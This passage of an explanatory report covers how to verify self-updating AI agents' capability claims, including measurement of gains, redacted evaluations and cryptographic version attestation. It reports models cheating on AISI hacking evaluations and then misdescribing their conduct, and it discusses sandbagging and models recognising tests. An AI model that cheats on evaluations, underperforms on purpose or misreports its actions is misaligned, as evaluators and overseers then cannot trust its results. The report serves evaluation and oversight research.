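| HyperAgents, Codex | Command line | +2.7 | 2 | 5 | +25% |

The two banking agents look equally good by success rate, but one lost ten tasks that the original could sometimes solve. The last agent in the table costs a quarter more to run and covers fewer tasks than before. Of the 11 agents whose success rate rose, eight cost more per attempt.

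Some of these gains and losses would appear in an unchanged agent too, as they did in *Phantom Gains*, so a count of lost tasks needs to be compared with the count from a frozen control. A split of 15 tasks gained and 4 lost is harder to attribute to chance than one of 4 gained and 3 lost.

### Where agents did improve

The clearest gains come from games. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had agents play chess against Stockfish, a strong program they weakened by limiting its search. After each round of 16 training games, the agent read the results and revised its saved tools, strategies and notes. It then played 12 held-out games, whose moves and results it never saw when revising.

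Over 20 rounds, Claude Fable 5's score in the held-out games rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, Claude Opus 5's rose from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from almost nothing to 36.9%. The starting scores come from 12 games each, so they could easily be off by 10 points or more. But the later scores are averages over five rounds, and the gains are too large and consistent to be mainly luck. Several other models stayed flat or declined under the same procedure, which suggests that the test hadn't become easier.

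What the agents saved, and whether they used it, explains much of the difference in how they improved. In one run, Fable 5 wrote its own chess engine and improved it after particular failures. After a mistake exposed its king, it added a search for ways out of check, and after it failed to win an endgame, it gave the engine more thinking time in endgames. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna ignored its saved tools in about 98% of the chess moves where they were relevant, and it barely improved.

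Gains against stronger opponents were usually smaller, but GPT-5.6 Sol gained more against them in the board game Hex, improving from 28.1% to 78.1%, compared with 40% to 77.5% in held-out games. Its average score in the dungeon game NetHack fell. Claude Opus 5 improved a lot at Go until an error in making a tool sharply lowered its score at the last checkpoint, which is a good reason for an operator to keep the earlier version.

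Singh and colleagues also measured what the learning cost. Until each model's progress levelled off, GPT-5.6 Sol gained the equivalent of about 30 points per $100 across the three board games, while Fable 5, which reached the highest scores, gained about 6. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from experience in the games, because an agent given the same computing time without feedback might also have written a decent chess engine.

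Another approach avoids the winner's curse by using no task scores during the search. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent read records of its earlier attempts to edit itself and fixed the problems it had run into, such as search results too long to read. The researchers followed two lines of descent for ten generations and tested the last agent in each, rather than picking a winner by score. They did this with two model families on three benchmarks, and in all six cases the two final agents scored higher on average than the original.

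The largest gain, which is probably real, was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 43.8% to 55.1%, or ten more tasks out of 89. Many of the other gains were only one to three tasks, and one agent did slightly worse than the original on a set of bug fixes in eight programming languages. The updated harnesses still helped when Yang and colleagues ran them on the other family of models. The searches cost $4.03 and $6.52, while searches that tested every candidate cost between $7.53 and $12.35. But the researchers ran only one search per model family, and they say further work should examine how consistently the gains arise.

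Zhang and colleagues also tested the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved agents with different models and tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench improved on the original harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on the Polyglot benchmark. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it solved 33.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 23.0% for the original harness. An agent that evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other programming languages as one that evolved on all of them. These results are hard to explain as an adaptation to one set of tasks. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%, but luck could explain a gain of that size. As with SelfSearch, each agent came from a single search, so the results are weak evidence of how often another run would do as well.

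### Why the results differ

An agent can improve a lot when one fixable weakness affects many tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine started with an editor that could only overwrite whole files, and the chess players started without an engine. A low score doesn't by itself mean that such a weakness exists. On Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues found that one model had 28 points left to gain and another had 46, yet the best update method added only 1.0 and 3.6. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash already solved 96.5% of the problems from a mathematics competition, so no update could have raised its score much.

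The ALFWorld results show how the model and the permitted changes interact. The original agent kept only the last two steps of its history, so it soon had no record of where it had looked.

| Update method | What it may edit | Gain with GPT-5.4 nano | Gain with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gain with GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessLens | Instructions, skills and tool descriptions | +3.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
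| Meta-Harness | Harness code | −1.6 | +30.3 | +16.4 |
| AHE | The whole workspace, including code | −0.1 | +31.7 | +23.6 |

Both methods that could edit code greatly helped two of the models. In one run, the only change was to lengthen the history, which raised the score by 29 points. HarnessLens could not edit the code that controlled the history, and GPT-5.4 nano gained little even from the methods that could. A large gain can therefore mainly reflect an obvious defect in the starting agent, and an operator who starts with a better harness shouldn't expect the same gain.

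A small test will miss a modest improvement and will sometimes show one that isn't there. In *Trace Evolution Bench* a single coding task is worth 2.5 points, so a real gain of 3 points would be almost impossible to detect. Twelve games per checkpoint were enough for Singh and colleagues because their best agents improved by more than 30 points. Test size alone may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

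### What a credible report contains

Somebody who reports that a self-update made an agent better should publish:

- the gain on held-out tasks, with a confidence interval, after checking by hand some of the answers that the grader marked wrong
- the scores of a frozen control that went through the same evaluation as many times as the new version
- the tasks that the parent could solve and the new version can't, next to the same count for the frozen control
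- the number of update runs, including the ones that failed, and the number of times each version was tested
- the cost of producing the update, and the change in what the agent costs to run

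## Capability claims that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders may be unable to confirm any of this even if an operator publishes all of it. How much they can confirm depends on the kind of *capability claim*, a statement that a version can or cannot do some task. An agent can prove that it can do a task by doing it, but no number of failures completely proves that it can't. Claims are harder to check when they rest on evidence that a company keeps private or on the agent's own report.

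### Showing that a version can do a task

Suppose an operator claims that its agent can repair corrupted databases. A checker can write 20 new repair jobs, hand them over after the operator freezes the version, and watch the agent attempt them. The jobs have to be new because the agent may have seen published ones in training or saved their solutions in memory. The checker doesn't need to see the weights or trust any earlier score. If the agent completes 15 of the 20 jobs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on jobs like these runs from 51% to 91%.

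The checker also has to look at how the agent succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking tasks that required finding a hidden string in a simulated system. All five cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of their 475 runs each, as The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched the internet for the answer or attacked machines outside the test. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) adds that some guessed.

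An agent that finds the string on a website has shown only that it can search the web. A checker therefore needs the full logs, and even those may not be enough. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the model it used to look for cases may have missed some.

### What a run of failures proves

If a version has a chance $p$ of succeeding at each attempt, the chance that it fails $n$ independent attempts in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with $n$ failures:

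$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 128 failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is 2.3%, the figure Xu and colleagues give for the maths problems that their untrained model didn't solve in 128 tries. Even at that rate, someone who could make 100 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures with no successes.

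The attempts also have to be independent, so the tester should restore the same memory before each one. The limit applies only to the prompts, tools and time allowed in the test. If all 128 attempts used a prompt that confused the model, the tester learns very little about what the model could do with a better prompt.

### Why a version may fail a task it can do

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by improving its prompt, giving it better tools or letting it make more attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the same weights, solved about three times as many programming tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved harness as in the original one, so a tester who used only the original would have badly underestimated the model.

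A claim that an agent cannot do something is especially hard to support when the agent updates itself, because it goes on improving its own harness after the test and may later find a method the tester missed. A tester who wants to support such a claim could first let the agent run its update loop on similar tasks in a closed environment, then test the best version it produces.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A developer might have trained it to hide a skill, or it might infer from its instructions that a high score would lead to restrictions. The $3/n$ limit then applies only to its success rate while it is sandbagging. A tester can try fine-tuning a copy on a few correct solutions, since this may bring out an existing skill much faster than it would teach a new one. Failing easy questions while solving harder ones of the same kind is another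 warning sign.

Reading the model's written reasoning can help too, but this is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AISI tested new models before their release, it found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Capability claims are even harder to check when a model can recognize tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as intended, so the figure doesn't directly apply to tests of skill. It also doesn't show whether the model acted differently as a result.

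The significance of this suspicion depends on how often the same model also suspects a test during ordinary work. If it does so in 5% of real tasks, it can tell tests from real use fairly well, and its behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If the rate in real tasks is also near 96%, the suspicion gives less reason to expect its behaviour to differ between tests and real use.

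### When a company withholds the evidence

In the autumn of 2026, METR, the evaluator that had investigated OpenAI's agents that summer, studied self-improvement at the scale of a company: how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors. METR used internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and about 15 interviews with staff, according to METR's summary, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

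METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI. One piece of public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

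METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic was entitled to redact anything non-public. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

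Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, also called the information commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether every redacted passage would have helped them.

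A reader can conclude that specialists with unusual access judged a roughly twofold speed-up likely. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also criticised Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a staff survey, which it only summarised. METR (2026) found that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

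Anthropic agreed with METR, but this adds little evidence because the company was about to go public when the assessment came out. Investors might welcome faster research even if regulators didn't.

A reader can't recalculate the estimate or decide whether another explanation fits the evidence better. That is a serious limitation because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also declined, in a few cases, to give METR information that it considered too sensitive. METR reports that its view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, so the information Anthropic withheld could have changed it again.

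A public summary can also be true and still differ from the private evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

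Someone who read only the public sentence might have imagined a speed-up of 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could make its redacted report a little easier to check by putting a hash of the full version in a transparency log. If a court or a parliament later obtained the full text, it could confirm that nobody had revised it since METR wrote it in November.

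### An agent's statements about itself

An agent will usually answer when asked which version it is. That answer comes from its system prompt, its memory or examples in its training, because a model cannot read its own weight file unless the harness gives it a tool to do so. If an operator changes the weights but not the prompt, the agent will probably keep giving the old name. In Irregular's experiment, where a coding agent retrained the model it ran on, later copies of the agent would have had no reason to call themselves anything new.

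Training can also teach a model the wrong name. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it often introduced itself as ChatGPT. The most likely reason is that its training data contained many of ChatGPT's answers. A wrong name may therefore be a reason to run an ancestry test, but it doesn't identify the parent model.

Agents' accounts of what they did are no more reliable. Help Net Security reports that when AISI asked models about their conduct in the hacking tests, the models named their violations and called them wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, even when models described actions that broke the rules, they often presented the actions as permitted. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

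An agent's view of its own abilities can also go out of date. If it gained a spreadsheet tool last night, an old note in its memory may still claim that it can't open spreadsheets. A tester can check how well an agent judges itself by asking it, before each task, for its probability of success. If $p_i$ is that forecast for task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the *Brier score* is

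$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose an agent gives itself a 90% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and solves 60. Its score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by answering "50%" every time.

The operator can give the agent a tool that looks up the current signed manifest when someone asks about its version. The agent's answer is then about as reliable as the lookup, but a customer who can read the manifest directly doesn't need to ask the agent.

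### A tested model that was not the released one

A capability claim can be accurate and still mislead if it concerns a different version. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417, which put the model second on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for chat, which Meta had not released. Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental version, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. When LMArena tested the released version, it came 32nd.

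The votes for the experimental model were real, so repeating the test on that model would not have revealed that the released Maverick was different. If LMArena had published a hash of the weights it tested, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have compared hashes and seen within minutes that the files didn't match. But LMArena would first have needed the weights, or a proof from Meta of which weights produced the answers.

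### Tying a result to a version

A tester can prevent this kind of confusion by fixing the version, the test and the predictions before anyone sees a result:

1. The tester registers a hash of the tasks, the grading code and the number of attempts in a transparency log.
2. The operator registers the manifest of the version to be tested, without having seen the tasks.
3. The operator registers a hash of its predicted scores.
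4. The tester runs every task from the same saved memory.
5. The tester signs a result that contains the hashes of the manifest and the test along with all the scores, and registers that too.
6. A customer asks for attestation of the running agent and compares its manifest hash with the one in the result.

The first two steps prevent the tester from choosing tasks to suit a known version and the operator from adapting the version to known tasks. Registering every test in advance also makes it harder to run ten tests and publish only the best result.

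The predictions show whether the operator understands what its agent's updates do. Hashing alone would not hide a prediction such as "62%", because anyone could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The operator therefore adds a long random number to the prediction before hashing, and reveals both afterwards.

The Llama 4 case lacked the last step. In the earlier example, the agent's manifest hash was 61d8 one day and b35e the next. A test result for 61d8 doesn't cover b35e, even though the manifests show that only the prompt and one tool changed.

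#### Who may publish the result

Outside testing makes a result more credible, but how much more depends on whether the operator could have blocked an unfavourable one. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its assessments without approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model design. In the separate study of research speed, Anthropic could redact anything non-public.

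UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator so far at the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, including the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A favourable result from them is weaker evidence because Anthropic could have refused permission to publish an unfavourable one.

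#### Testing inside attested hardware

Sometimes the operator won't share its weights and the tester won't share its questions, which the operator could train on. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the test inside trusted hardware, without exposing the model or the sensitive data. The hardware can then sign the score together with hashes of the model and the test.

This still depends on the hardware makers and, given the attacks described earlier, on who has physical access to the machine. The test is therefore best run in a data centre that neither side controls.

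#### Testing under a zero-knowledge proof

The tester can ask for a cryptographic proof instead of relying on hardware. Liang and colleagues' system proves a model's score on a whole test. FlashProve proves individual answers, so the tester would grade them and check that each one came from the committed weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents this check as a way to detect when someone has secretly substituted another model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out that outside evaluators need it too, because they can't otherwise confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves.

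Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick. The provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. If an agent changed its weights every night, there would be time to make a new commitment after each change. At about 110 tokens a second, proofs for a test of 1,000 short questions, each filling a 1,024-token window, would take about 2.6 hours on one graphics chip. Checking them at 17 seconds each would take nearly five hours on an ordinary processor.

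The obstacle to using FlashProve for agents is its context limit. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), and a single step of an agent's work often needs far more.

Like most such proofs, FlashProve's also cover only a whole-number version of the model. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's first choice of token at every position. Testers should therefore test the whole-number version, and customers should receive it too. Otherwise the tested model would differ from the one customers receive, as with Llama 4, though to a lesser degree.

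*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that proves answers from a model as providers normally serve it, with ordinary arithmetic and random sampling. Its proofs also cover the numerical precision, the hidden prompt and the amount of hidden reasoning. In calibration on five models, the system wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix calculations. Covering the hidden prompt matters for self-updating agents, which often rewrite it. A customer could confirm that the prompt matched the one used in the test without reading it. Tool code would still need separate evidence.

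### How long a result lasts

Strictly, a test result lapses as soon as the manifest hash changes, which for a self-updating agent may be the next morning. Published assessments take much longer. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, and that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier. METR's review of the report came out on 5 November, 113 days after the cut-off, by which time an agent that updated itself every night would have gone through 113 more versions.

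A claim that an agent can do something often remains true after a small update, although Wang and colleagues found that all 16 of their updated agents no longer solved some tasks that the originals sometimes could. The operator can check whether such a claim still holds by rerunning a sample of the tasks. An update can more easily make false a claim that an agent cannot do something, because one new tool may immediately give the agent the ability it lacked.

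An operator could instead define in advance which changes can be made to an agent before a test result no longer applies. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a similar approach for whole models, in which Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. For an agent, the scope might allow new memories and small edits to the prompt for a week, but require a new test after any change to the weights or tools. Someone would have to show that changes within the scope rarely affect the result, by testing several versions from before and after such changes.

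The alternative is to test every version, which is expensive for "cannot" claims. It takes about 300 failed attempts to support a claim that an agent succeeds at a dangerous task at most 1% of the time, and the tester can't simply add up failures from different nights, because the agent's version changes nightly. At a dollar a run, nightly tests would cost about $110,000 a year for one ability. If the agent combined its changes into one new version a week, the same tests would cost about $16,000 a year.
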